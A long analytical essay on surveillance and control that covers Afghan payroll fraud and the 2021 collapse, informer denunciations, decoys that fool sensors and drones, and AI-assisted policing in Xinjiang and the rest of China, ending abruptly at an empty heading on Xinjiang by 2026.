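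Paper rosters were easy to fake. Stars and Stripes (2015) reported that investigators in Herat found a roster with check marks in place of soldiers' signatures, apparently all made by the same person. In 2016 the Pentagon therefore ordered a computerized payroll, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which cost $64.8 million. The contract required a link to a separate database of fingerprints and other biometric records. If each salary had to match a real person's biometric record, officials could not invent a soldier or enroll one man twice.

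SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) found that the Pentagon had accepted and paid for the payroll system without the link to biometric records. Clerks typed in biometric numbers by hand, and the DoD Office of Inspector General had already warned that nothing confirmed the numbers were genuine. Among 175,195 payroll records, SIGAR found 7,100 duplicate national identification numbers, two people recorded as born in 1900 and one recorded as joining the army in 2050.

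A working link would have caught many of these errors, but a fingerprint shows only that a man once enrolled, not that he was at his post in a given month. For attendance, the system relied on records entered by the defense ministry's own staff. The finance ministry could then change the list of payments without the Americans noticing, as long as the total stayed the same. Pentagon officials said the Afghans had delayed linking the payroll to the government's accounts because doing so would have ended "the most productive corruption stream within the pay process."

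The new system removed some ghost soldiers. Its count was about 58,000 lower than the Afghans' previously reported strength, according to Task & Purpose. But the people who could have corrected the remaining false records often profited from them. The Americans could have withheld money, but they feared this would weaken the army during the war.

On June 24, 2021, the payroll system listed 111,850 police and recorded 96.5 percent of them as present for duty. On August 14, when the Taliban held most of the country, it listed 112,924 and recorded 93.5 percent as present.

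Real soldiers, meanwhile, often went unpaid. Between January and September 2020, almost $55 million in salaries never reached the people registered to receive it.

### The surrender bargains

The Taliban took most districts by negotiation. Once their fighters had surrounded an outpost, a Taliban commander or a member of one of the movement's "Invitation and Guidance Committees" telephoned the officer in charge. The Taliban also sent village elders and pressured soldiers' families. Men who handed over their weapons could go home, sometimes with money for the journey. In Laghman province, talks over seven outposts lasted ten days and ended with safe passage for at least 120 soldiers and police.

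The Taliban's offers to garrisons were compellence, and they met most of Schelling's conditions. The demand was clear, the threat was believable, and elders vouched for the promise of safety. The Taliban also had a reason to keep that promise while the war continued, because each garrison that got home alive made the next offer more convincing.

A commander's best choice depended on what he expected other commanders to do. As an invented example, suppose ten outposts guard a province, and each one that fights adds 10 percentage points to the chance of holding it. A commander values a successful defense at 10, because he keeps his job and home, surrender at 0, and being overrun at −30, because he will probably die.

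If he expects all ten outposts to fight, the defense is certain to succeed and fighting is worth 10 to him. If two surrender, the chance of success falls to 80 percent and fighting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, which is still better than surrender. If three surrender, the chance falls to 70 percent and fighting is worth −2. He and the other six should then take the deal, so all ten outposts fall even though the last seven are as well armed as before.

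Now suppose that American air support adds 40 percentage points to the chance of success, up to a maximum of 100 percent. If three outposts surrender, the other seven are still certain to hold the province, so they keep fighting. The remaining commanders would give up only after seven surrenders. Taking away the aircraft therefore weakens the defense and also makes each commander depend much more on the others to keep fighting.

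The three surrenders don't have to happen, as long as the other commanders believe they did. In Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some police began to fight because they had not heard about a deal. The Taliban told them through loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered. Elsewhere the Taliban claimed that the United States had secretly promised them the territory, and the secret annexes to the Doha agreement made the claim harder to disprove. A former official told SIGAR that unpaid police accepted money and left their posts. Soldiers nearby assumed that the police had made a deal and would leave them to be killed, so they ran too.

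Trust in the Taliban's promise also mattered. If the commander in the example thinks the Taliban may kill him later, and so values surrender at −12, he will fight until six other outposts have given up. The Taliban killed some of the men who surrendered, but many of those killings came after the war, when they could no longer affect anyone's decision to fight.

Loyalty and hatred of the Taliban kept some units fighting even after they had no chance of winning. A former deputy defense minister said that 4,000 members of the security forces died between July 1 and August 15, and that another 1,000 were missing. But even willing fighters needed to believe that others would stay. On August 14, an Afghan squadron commander reached Kabul with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. When they learned the next day that President Ghani had left the country, everyone who could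 fly left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan.

### Weighing the explanations

The American withdrawal best explains the timing of the collapse. Corruption, ghost soldiers who existed only on the payroll, and quarrels in Kabul had weakened the army for years without bringing down the government. In 2015 the Taliban held Kunduz for 15 days before American forces helped retake it. In 2021 Afghan soldiers received no such help and knew not to expect any.

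The United States made matters worse by leaving the Afghan government out of the talks. This suggested that Washington had already chosen the winner, and it left Ghani unsure what the Americans had agreed to. Zan Times (2022) reported that the first cause of the collapse on SIGAR's list was the government's failure to recognize that the Americans would leave. Ghani had some reason to doubt it. The United States had abandoned earlier plans to withdraw, a 2014 security agreement required two years' notice to end it, and American officials kept describing the withdrawal as conditional on progress toward peace. Ghani did not announce a national security strategy until July 26, 2021, and it assumed that he had six months.

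A better-planned withdrawal might have kept the aircraft flying longer. However, David Barno, a retired general who had commanded American forces in Afghanistan, told SIGAR that contractors could not have worked there safely without troops to protect them. Senior American officers wanted to keep a few thousand soldiers in the country. Keeping them there would probably have postponed the collapse, but the Taliban had threatened to resume attacks on them if they stayed past May 1.

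The army's dependence on foreign technology helps explain why the republic collapsed so quickly. When Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989, the government they had supported lasted three more years. Thomas Barfield, a historian of Afghanistan, credits its president, Mohammad Najibullah, who was a more capable leader than Ghani. Soviet money and weapons also kept arriving for most of that time, whereas Ghani's army lost its air support and mechanics within months. But one former interior minister said that nobody wanted to die for Ghani, and working helicopters could not have made soldiers loyal to him.

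Corruption was a major cause of the collapse. It left soldiers hungry and unpaid and convinced many that their leaders were there to steal. The United States contributed by allying with warlords and spending money faster than anyone could track it. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) reports $36.3 billion in U.S. funding for governance and social and economic development alone.

The 2004 constitution gave the president great power over the provinces, and Ghani used it to override local wishes. In 2015 tribal elders in Uruzgan asked him to replace a dead police chief with the man's brother. He refused, and nearly 200 security posts fell in the following months as police changed sides. In 2021 his national security adviser, who had no military background, phoned orders to unit commanders. Giving power to regional strongmen might not have saved the Republic. They complained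 that Kabul had denied them weapons, but several had exaggerated their strength, and their militias dissolved as soon as they fled or surrendered.

The Taliban leaders' sanctuary in Pakistan helps explain why the movement was still there to fight in 2021. But the sanctuary had protected them for nearly twenty years, so it can't explain why the army collapsed when it did. Most of the northern provinces that fell early are on the border with Central Asia, not Pakistan.

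SIGAR's findings call for some caution because the Pentagon and the State Department refused to let it interview their staff. Its account of the last months relies heavily on former Afghan officials, who had good reason to blame Ghani, the Americans or each other. Several former American officials told SIGAR that the effort to build a stable democracy might have failed under any strategy. They could be right, but hindsight may have made the failure seem more inevitable to them than it was.

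### The biometric records left behind

American forces had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in Afghanistan to gain what the Pentagon called "identity dominance." Commanders encouraged troops to record anyone living where they operated, as well as local employees and Afghans in military training. Troops also recorded each person's home, job and tribe where possible.

The Pentagon said after the collapse that it had protected its own data. The Afghan government's databases were a greater worry. They included the biometric system meant to check the payroll and the system for the national electronic identity card. SIGAR received reports that the Taliban had tried to summon former government employees to help them get into the servers, but it could not establish whether anybody had wiped the data first. The United States had also given Afghan forces more than 1,200 biometric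 identification systems, and nearly all such equipment stayed in the country.

The Taliban promised an amnesty but did not consistently honor it. The United Nations recorded 160 extrajudicial killings and 178 arrests of former officials and members of the security forces during the Taliban's first ten months in power. It is not known how many of these depended on captured records. People in a village or city neighborhood often knew who had served in the army, and the Taliban could ask them. The databases would have been most useful for identifying people who had moved to places where nobody knew them.

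### Taliban rule since 2021

The Taliban were still in power when SIGAR published its last report in December 2025. They took control of the country with far less technology than the Republic had, and they have faced no rebellion as large as their own. In 2022 the largest armed opposition group claimed 3,000 fighters, but SIGAR found signs of its presence in only four provinces.

The Taliban took power with several advantages. Long before 2021 they had appointed "shadow" governors and officials in much of the country, so they did not have to build a government from nothing. They recruited through personal contacts, and their fighters often served beside brothers and cousins in districts they knew well. This gave the Taliban much of the local knowledge that American forces had tried to get from drones and databases. Their opponents also have no foreign army behind them and no sanctuary like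 the one the Taliban had in Pakistan.

The Taliban found people to work for them, too. They claim that about 4,300 members of the old air force have joined theirs, including 33 pilots. According to American intelligence, the pilots said that they needed jobs and that the Taliban were the most reliable employer in the country.

The Taliban's control extends to rules the Republic could not enforce. In April 2022 they banned opium poppies, which years of American-funded programs had failed to suppress. The United Nations estimated that cultivation fell by about 95 percent the following year, although many farmers lost most of their income.

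Taliban rule is weak evidence that a government can provide much with little technology. Afghanistan remains very poor and dependent on foreign aid, and the United States alone has appropriated about $3.47 billion for it since the takeover. The Taliban also keep order partly through fear, and they bar girls from school after the sixth grade. Their rule does show that a movement with deep local roots can keep a population obedient without advanced surveillance, at least while its enemies are weak and divided. The Taliban still want the technology, and by 2025 their police were watching Kabul through about 90,000 cameras.

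## How watched populations mislead surveillance and targeting systems

People change what they do when they know that someone is watching them and may act on what they reveal. Terrain does not react to being observed, so a survey team can map an Afghan valley once and rely on the map for years. People can also mislead an observer on purpose, whereas a faulty gauge on a truck engine misleads a mechanic only by accident.

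Some people under surveillance hide from it, for instance by staying off the phone. Others supply false signals, such as a decoy tank made of wood. People can also use the system for private purposes, for instance by telling an army that a business rival is an insurgent. An army may at least realize that it knows little about people who hide. It is less likely to notice a false signal, because the signal looks like the information it was hoping for. A private accusation can lead it to attack someone who was no threat.

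### Why people inform on their neighbors

Armies fighting insurgents rely heavily on informers because they can seldom find the enemy themselves. Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with insurgents. Captured papers and photographs are hard to interpret, and torture often produces false confessions. The best intelligence is usually what residents volunteer, including denunciations of particular people.

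Kalyvas calls a denunciation political if the informer acts mainly out of loyalty to a cause, and malicious if the motive is personal. Some people inform out of envy or to take revenge on fighters who mistreated them. Others accuse a neighbor out of fear, to clear their own names. A malicious denunciation can still be true. During the Second World War, a woman who had not received her share of the coffee British agents brought correctly informed the Germans that the agents passed through the Norwegian village of Telavaag. The Germans burned down the village and deported its men.

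Almost every village has somebody with a reason to inform, so Kalyvas thinks the risk of retaliation does more than motive to determine who talks. The victim's family may denounce the informer to the other side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a villager values getting rid of a rival at 10 and would lose 100 if the rival's family had the insurgents kill him. He gains by informing only if the chance of being killed is below 10 percent. Where the army and the insurgents are equally strong, the chance might be 40 percent, so he keeps quiet even if his rival is an insurgent. Where the army patrols daily and the insurgents visit occasionally, the chance might be 5 percent, so he informs.

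Kalyvas therefore expects denunciations to lead to the most killing where one side is dominant but its control is incomplete. A side with complete control can detect disloyalty directly, and people who know this seldom risk being disloyal. On this account, an army gets the least help from informers in evenly contested areas, where it may need it most. Where honest witnesses feel safe enough to talk, people making false accusations also feel safe enough to do so.

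An army can try to check what informers tell it. In Kenya in the 1950s, the British had several hooded informers look at the same suspects, expecting two or three of them to recognize a real insurgent. The German army in the Soviet Union publicly whipped some false accusers. But Kalyvas found few cases of effective checking in civil wars, because checking requires firm control and an efficient bureaucracy. American commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar considered showing local sheikhs a list of 1,400 suspects, then dropped the idea because few sheikhs would openly confirm or deny a name. Quotas like those of the Phoenix program reduce accuracy further.

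Killing the wrong people can still frighten others into obedience. A 1921 British intelligence report concluded that all but one of the people the Irish Republican Army had killed as informers had told the British nothing, but that the campaign against informers was still highly effective. Kalyvas explains that informing is secret, so neighbors cannot tell whether a victim was guilty. If they believe the killers have sources in the village and avoid obvious mistakes, they usually assume the victim had done something.

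### False tips in Afghanistan after 2001

The American mistakes in Kandahar province in 2002 were obvious to local people. The journalist Anand Gopal, in *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, describes how the governor, Gul Agha Sherzai, became the main supplier to the American base there, providing land, gravel, fuel, gunmen and intelligence. Special forces and CIA officers spent hours each day reading reports, almost all of them from Sherzai's network. But al-Qaeda had left the province, and senior Taliban officials were surrendering. Sherzai's men could please the Americans and make money only by finding enemies, so they named his rivals.

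Hajji Burget Khan was an elderly tribal leader in the district of Maiwand who had persuaded hundreds of former Taliban fighters to support the new government. In May 2002, American-led troops raided his home, shot him and took away 55 men, nearly all the adult men in the village. Burget Khan died, and the Americans released the others after five days. The Americans had intelligence that he was meeting senior Taliban leaders, which was true, but he was meeting them to persuade them to back the government.

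That August, American forces arrested all 95 police officers in one Maiwand precinct as suspected militants, and Sherzai's men took over their posts. A government spokesman later admitted that officials had no hard evidence against the police, who were loyal to another local leader. Akhtar Mansour, a former Taliban commander from the same area, had retired and offered to support the government. He fled to Pakistan when he learned that he was on an American target list and later became the Taliban's leader.

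Kandahar does not fit Kalyvas's theory neatly, because there was almost no insurgency and the Americans and their allies were in firm control. But the Americans could not see for themselves who was working against them, and Sherzai's victims had no strong rival army to complain to, so his men could make false accusations at little risk.

Gopal relies partly on people who had suffered under Sherzai's rule and had reason to blame him. But former special forces soldiers also said they had let his intelligence chief do as he liked in return for information. In *Kafka in Cuba, a Follow-Up Report*, Clark (2021) found a similar pattern among Afghans whom the United States sent to Guantanamo Bay. Clark reports that American payments for tips set off waves of false claims, and that allied commanders used American forces against personal enemies. None of the eight prisoners Clark studied in detail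 had been captured on a battlefield. For most of them, knowing who had informed on them or handed them over explained their detention better than the official allegations did.

The problem lasted long after 2002. The New York Times reports that many Afghans say Abdul Raziq, Kandahar's police chief, used American support to pursue a vendetta against his tribe's rivals. Most of the American leaders it interviewed said he had seemed the only partner able to push back the Taliban there. "We knew what we were doing, but we didn't think we had a choice," said Ensher, formerly the top American civilian official in Kandahar.

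SIGAR (2026) concludes that alliances with corrupt and abusive strongmen strengthened the insurgency. False tips were only one way this happened. In Maiwand, though, people who had welcomed the Americans turned against them because of the raids.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

In the 1960s the United States hoped electronic sensors would help it cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to the South. American aircraft had been chasing trucks there one at a time since December 1964. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, scientists advising the Pentagon proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors, which they thought might be in place about a year after approval.

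The Americans eventually dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail, according to John Correll. The system, known as Igloo White, picked up sounds and vibrations on the ground and relayed them through aircraft overhead. Computers helped analysts work out where trucks were moving so planners could send bombers.

The Air Force claimed to have destroyed thousands of trucks, but other American officials at the time thought its totals were too high. The sensors could detect something moving along a road, but not whether the bombs had destroyed it. Crews often had to judge this at night, over forest. The campaign's totals therefore had some of the same weaknesses as the body count.

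The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, a website about the route, repeats stories that they moved the devices or drove trucks in circles around them to imitate a large convoy, but says the stories are unverified. The inflated totals do not prove that such tricks worked, because hopeful counting could also have produced them. *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, warns that a system that succeeds brilliantly in tests may fail against a real enemy.

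### Serbian decoys in 1999

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia provides better evidence of deception. A pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled flying more than 10,000 feet above the ground to avoid guns and shoulder-launched missiles. From that height, the pilot saw Serbian troops driving between villages in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules protected from attack. The pilot also saw more decoys as the war went on. A decoy could pass for a tank at that height, and a crew that hit one might well report destroying a real tank.

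American commanders said after the war that NATO had disabled around 120 tanks. Investigators then searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter. The Independent reported that a leaked Air Force document listed only 58 accurate strikes on vehicles and guns, compared with the 744 NATO had called confirmed. But a later official assessment, summarized in Hansard (2000), the British parliamentary record, concluded that NATO had destroyed or damaged 93 tanks and self-propelled guns. There was physical evidence that 26 had been destroyed, 14 of them tanks.

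The lowest figure is probably misleading. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* explains that the leaked document was a working draft based on data from July 1999. According to the same magazine's *True Blue*, the investigators examined equipment still in Kosovo, and the Yugoslav army could have taken damaged vehicles with it when it withdrew. The decoys drew some attacks, but the surviving evidence cannot show how many.

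### Fake Patriot batteries in Ukraine

Decoys still work against drones that film their targets up close. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two American air defense officers assigned to support Ukraine, describes how Ukraine uses them to protect its Patriot batteries, which shoot down ballistic missiles. Ukrainian units build imitation radars and launchers from wood, metal and broken equipment. Russian officials had claimed by May 2025 to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots.

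Russian officials also had reasons to exaggerate, so decoys may not explain all the false claims. But the officers give good reasons why decoys would work. Jamming and air defenses have pushed both sides toward cheap drones with low-resolution video, so a decoy does not need to be perfect. Real Patriot crews strictly limit their radar and radio signals, which makes a silent decoy more believable. Analysts may recognize the decoy when they review the footage, but by then the real battery has had time to fire or move.

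Forces News' *The art of deception* describes a Russian video of a drone strike on an inflatable decoy that looked like an expensive rocket launcher. The decoy's designer told the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, in *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine*, that even a suspected decoy is useful because doubt slows the attacker's decisions. He has an interest in praising decoys, but the claim is plausible. Russia also uses decoys, which made up 38 percent of the drones in its attacks in December 2025, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

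### What AI changes

AI can compare far more sources than a human analyst, which should make some deception harder. A wooden radar may fool a camera but not a receiver that detects radar signals. But the receiver is much less useful if the real radars are usually silent too.

Iran used decoys in 2026 despite its attackers' AI-assisted targeting. Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues report in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that after five weeks of strikes, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact. The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes* adds that analysts believed many of the sites hit contained dummies. Bunkers and quick repairs also protected the launchers. Nobody has published how often the software mistook a decoy for a real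 target.

Surveillance has been more successful against ordinary people who want to stay anonymous. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* says that facial recognition, movement tracking and predictive policing have made it significantly harder for dissidents to organize without being identified. People can use a false name online more easily than they can change their faces and daily movements.

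What people think is harder to observe, especially if they are afraid. Political scientist Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* argues that people under repression change their behavior, which leaves less useful information for training AI. Yang tested this idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). The AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and its performance dropped further during crises, when people revealed what they really thought.

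More data did not easily solve the problem, although Yang found that material from freer countries could help. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that posts on X or Facebook could supply political language missing from domestic platforms, but that this also has limits. Users also keep inventing puns and coded phrases. These findings concern text censorship and may not apply to software that tracks phones or faces.

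Combining sources can also make a false accusation look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the men in a district are insurgents, and that an informer is four times as likely to name any given insurgent as any given innocent man. One report raises the chance that a man is an insurgent from 5 percent to about 17 percent. Reports from three independent informers raise it to about 77 percent. If all three are repeating the same rumor, the chance is still about 17 percent, but software that treats the reports as independent will calculate 77 percent.

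Human analysts made similar mistakes without AI. Clark found that the Guantanamo files relied on hearsay and unverified intelligence reports, and that testimony obtained through torture sometimes led to more arrests. Software could spread an error much further. If a program had raised the risk score of everyone in contact with Burget Khan, one false accusation could have put hundreds of his visitors under suspicion. Better surveillance might even have supported the case against him, because phone records and drone video would have shown his meetings with Taliban leaders but not what he was trying to achieve.

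The people running such a system must also choose the threshold score at which they act. Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, points out that a low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, while a high one leaves gaps that opponents can exploit. A low threshold also helps anyone with a grudge, since a single false report may be enough to trigger action.

AI could help expose false accusers by tracing reports to their original source and checking how earlier tips turned out. In Kandahar, even a simple count would have shown that nearly all the intelligence came from the network of one governor, Sherzai. But checking earlier tips requires accurate records of past raids. American officials called the raid on Burget Khan's village "definitely a success," and a program using that verdict would have rated Sherzai's network as more reliable.

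## Mass surveillance in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. Since late 2016 the government has tracked their phones, cars, travel and visitors, and known attacks by Uyghur militants have become rarer. Xinjiang is the leading case of digital surveillance accompanying lasting control of a population that had resisted. But the government also recruited tens of thousands of police and interned perhaps a million people or more, so it isn't clear how much the technology contributed or whether it saved any labor.

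In July 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, overwhelmed the local security forces. Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from 31 cities, according to *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, Zenz's 2018 testimony to the US Congress, which was based on research with James Leibold. After more attacks, the government declared a "war on terror" in 2014. Leibold argues in *The Spectre of Insecurity* that party leaders irrationally feared the country would break apart and had decided that accommodating ethnic minorities did not work. In August 2016 they put Xinjiang under Chen Quanguo, who had built a dense network of street police stations in Tibet.

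### What the platform collected

Police and other officials in Xinjiang used a phone app to exchange information with a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a German security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app from November 2017. The researchers could not log in or examine the central system, so their analysis is good evidence of what officials had to collect and investigate, but not of how the central software assessed people.

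The platform drew on street cameras, some with facial recognition, and on devices that recorded the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints, housing compounds and schools supplied records of who had passed through. The police also had data on electricity use, visits to gas stations and package deliveries. Officials typed in much of the rest, including people's height, blood type, car color, relatives and bank accounts. Each person's identity card number linked their records.

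The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who had returned from abroad, and households that used an unusual amount of electricity. Officials also had to look for 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship.

Avoiding surveillance could attract attention. The list included people who had given up their smartphones and people who rarely used their front door. If a phone, identity card or car disappeared from the records, the platform could prompt an investigation. This partly solved a problem that American forces had in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they often did not know who was hiding from them. It worked only because the state already had records of nearly everyone and could notice when someone disappeared from them.

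Much of the surveillance in Xinjiang needed little AI. Human Rights Watch found that many of the flags came from simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. Researchers do not know how much the central system also used more advanced methods.

### What police did with a flag

The platform sent officials "investigative missions" about the people it had flagged. An official would find the person, ask about relatives, travel or phone use, and report whether the case needed further investigation. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

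The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), a leaked order, reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern prefectures from June 19 to 25, 2017.

| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
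| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Police detained about two-thirds of the people flagged, and the wording suggests they wanted to detain most of the others. Even if police cleared everyone in the last row, they cleared fewer than one in fifty of those flagged.

This happened even though the data were flawed. According to the same bulletin, some of the people flagged had moved away or died, and others were using borrowed identity cards or phones registered to someone else. It instructed local officials to treat such cases as "hidden dangers" and search harder. Officials also had to enter anyone they considered unreliable into the platform, so their suspicions could lead to further warnings about that person.

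Family ties could be enough to bring someone under suspicion. *The Karakax List* analyzes a leaked file on 311 people from one county who had been in the camps. All of them had relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. Officials may have compiled the file because of those relatives, so it does not prove that having such relatives was the reason for every detention. In many cases the file also records whether officials thought the person should be released.

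Detention then produced more leads, much as it had for the American raiding teams in Iraq. *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in May 2017. A scan of her phone showed she had been in contact with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan. Her interrogators wanted to catch "returning terrorists," so she telephoned the Uyghur woman to please them.

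Surveillance in Xinjiang therefore did not let the state single out only the people who had done something wrong. The state set a very low threshold for suspicion and accepted that it would imprison large numbers of innocent people. Meserole asked in 2018 why gathering information should work better than mass imprisonment. In Xinjiang the state did both, using the information to decide whom to imprison.

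### The Chinese government's account

Chinese officials say the camps were "vocational education and training centers" meant to prevent terrorism. In March 2019, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. The June bulletin was part of a leak that ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published in 2019 and describes in *About the China Cables investigation*. ICIJ reported that the government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news."

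The violence was real and included the 2014 bombing of an Urumqi market. But Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the definitions can cover an "abnormal" beard, and the government restricts independent reporting. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many of the 13,000 had planned or committed violence.

The government's own budgets contradict its description of the camps as vocational training centers. China Brief's *Xinjiang’s Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* (2018) shows that spending on vocational education fell in 2017, while the budget items that paid for nearly all security construction rose by almost 20 billion yuan. Spending on prisons doubled, but the courts and prosecutors got little or no extra money. Later leaks also contradict the government's description. Zenz's *Xinjiang Police Files* describes camp guards with military assault weapons and leaders'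 demands that guards shoot people who tried to escape.

The UN human rights office published its own assessment on August 31, 2022 (OHCHR, 2022). It found that "serious human rights violations" had taken place under the government's policies against terrorism and extremism, according to WorldECR's *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns* (2022). Its concerns included torture and detention without charge.

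Nobody outside the Chinese government knows exactly how many people it interned. Zenz argues in *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* that a leaked speech the minister gave in June 2018 supports estimates of between one and two million. The minister also described Xi's support for spending more on detention facilities and staff.

### The people behind the system

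In Chen's first year, Xinjiang advertised more security jobs than in the previous decade. About 86 percent were for assistant police, who patrolled the streets, staffed checkpoints, watched camera feeds and searched phones. Many worked at new "convenience police stations," which stood every 300 to 500 meters in the centers of large cities. The government had built or renovated about 7,300 of them by March 2017.

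| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security jobs advertised | 64,505 from 2006 to summer 2016 | 100,680 in the next 12 months |
| Domestic security spending | 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 | 57.95 billion yuan in 2017 |
| Security spending per person in Xinjiang | 1,255 yuan in 2016 | 2,417 yuan in 2017 |
| Average for all Chinese regions | 672 yuan in 2016 | 763 yuan in 2017 |

Xinjiang does not publish its police numbers, so Zenz estimates them from job advertisements. If three-quarters of the advertised jobs were filled, the region had about 113,000 police in 2017, or 478 for every 100,000 people. The estimated rate for China as a whole was 212, and East Germany had about 453 in 1989, not counting its secret police.

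In addition to using police, the authorities had since 2014 sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents. From October 2016, officials also had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes, where they entered information about the household into the app or similar ones. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse.

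Some of the new police were Uyghurs. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) found that assistant police jobs paid well and required little education, which attracted many applicants from ethnic minorities. People who might otherwise have been poor and resentful therefore had a reason to support the state. This resembled collaboration with an occupier, and fear may have strengthened it, because the crackdown also targeted officials whom the authorities thought disloyal.

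### What the money bought

Xinjiang's security budget grew from 5.45 billion yuan in 2007 to more than 30 billion in 2016, according to China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (2018). It nearly doubled the following year. After adjusting for lower prices and wages in China, spending per person in 2017 was about a third higher than in the United States.

Buildings accounted for much of the increase in spending. In a sample of counties with large Muslim populations, construction and other capital spending made up about 70 percent of the two budget categories that grew most. The budget line that covers most police wages contributed little to the increase, but this does not show that the assistants cost little, because some of their pay may have come from other parts of the budget.

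Spending on technology is harder to isolate. Investment in Xinjiang's entire information and communications sector rose from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 13.6 billion in 2016, and the government planned 24 billion for 2017. These totals include ordinary telephone and internet networks, so they are not directly comparable to the security budget.

### Did the technology replace people?

At the height of the crackdown, the surveillance technology mostly directed human personnel. Urumqi had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and about 1,000 staff to monitor them. Yet the city also had an estimated 86,000 police, assistants and volunteers watching small zones within its neighborhoods. Zenz concludes that Chinese officials overstated what digital policing could do and that it still depended on mass recruitment.

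Flags also created work for officials. If checking each flag took two officials a day, the 24,412 flags from that week in June would have kept almost 7,000 officials busy full-time for seven days, not counting the work of guarding and feeding the people they detained. One official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. In 2019 Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labor, but expected them to automate some of the data collection.

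The technology probably saved some labor, because without it officials would have needed far longer to find a person's relatives or trace a car. It also let the state put fewer restrictions on people it trusted. Under Mao Zedong, the police could detain anyone who left the place where they were registered to live. The platform let the authorities confine some people to their villages while others traveled to work, so the economy suffered less. But the state used the labor it saved to watch more people more closely, rather than to employ fewer police.

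### Facial recognition and protest in the rest of China

The effect of surveillance technology in Xinjiang can't be isolated, because the cameras, police and camps all arrived at about the same time. The best-known attempt to separate these effects, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), uses data from across China. It combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition from 2013 to 2019.

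Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look useless or even harmful, because the places with the most facial recognition also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. They used a statistical program to find the conditions that made unrest more likely, such as particular combinations of thunder, rain and visibility on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

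Facial recognition bought by the police reduced the number of incidents that favorable weather led to. Suppose that such weather normally leads to four additional incidents. Where the police had a stock of the technology one standard deviation above the average, it would lead to about three. If they had also bought many high-resolution cameras, it would lead to about two or fewer. Cameras without the software had no such effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

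The result is plausible but not very precise. For facial recognition alone, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Although the weather was outside anyone's control, the police chose how much technology to buy, and forces that bought more may also have changed their methods in other ways. The records of unrest come from news reports, which the government can censor, although the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

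One study found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is better evidence of technology replacing people than anything from Xinjiang. Xinjiang may differ because its police were visiting, questioning and detaining a large part of the population, which takes far more people than identifying the participants in an occasional protest. The study also provides little evidence about Xinjiang, because its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by regional governments, which made up almost 40 percent of police contracts there.

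Eddie Yang's research on censorship found that the AI he tested performed worst in a crisis, which is less encouraging for autocrats. Both findings could be right, because faces are harder to disguise than opinions. Neither study covers the language models that have become available since.

### Xinjiang by 2026

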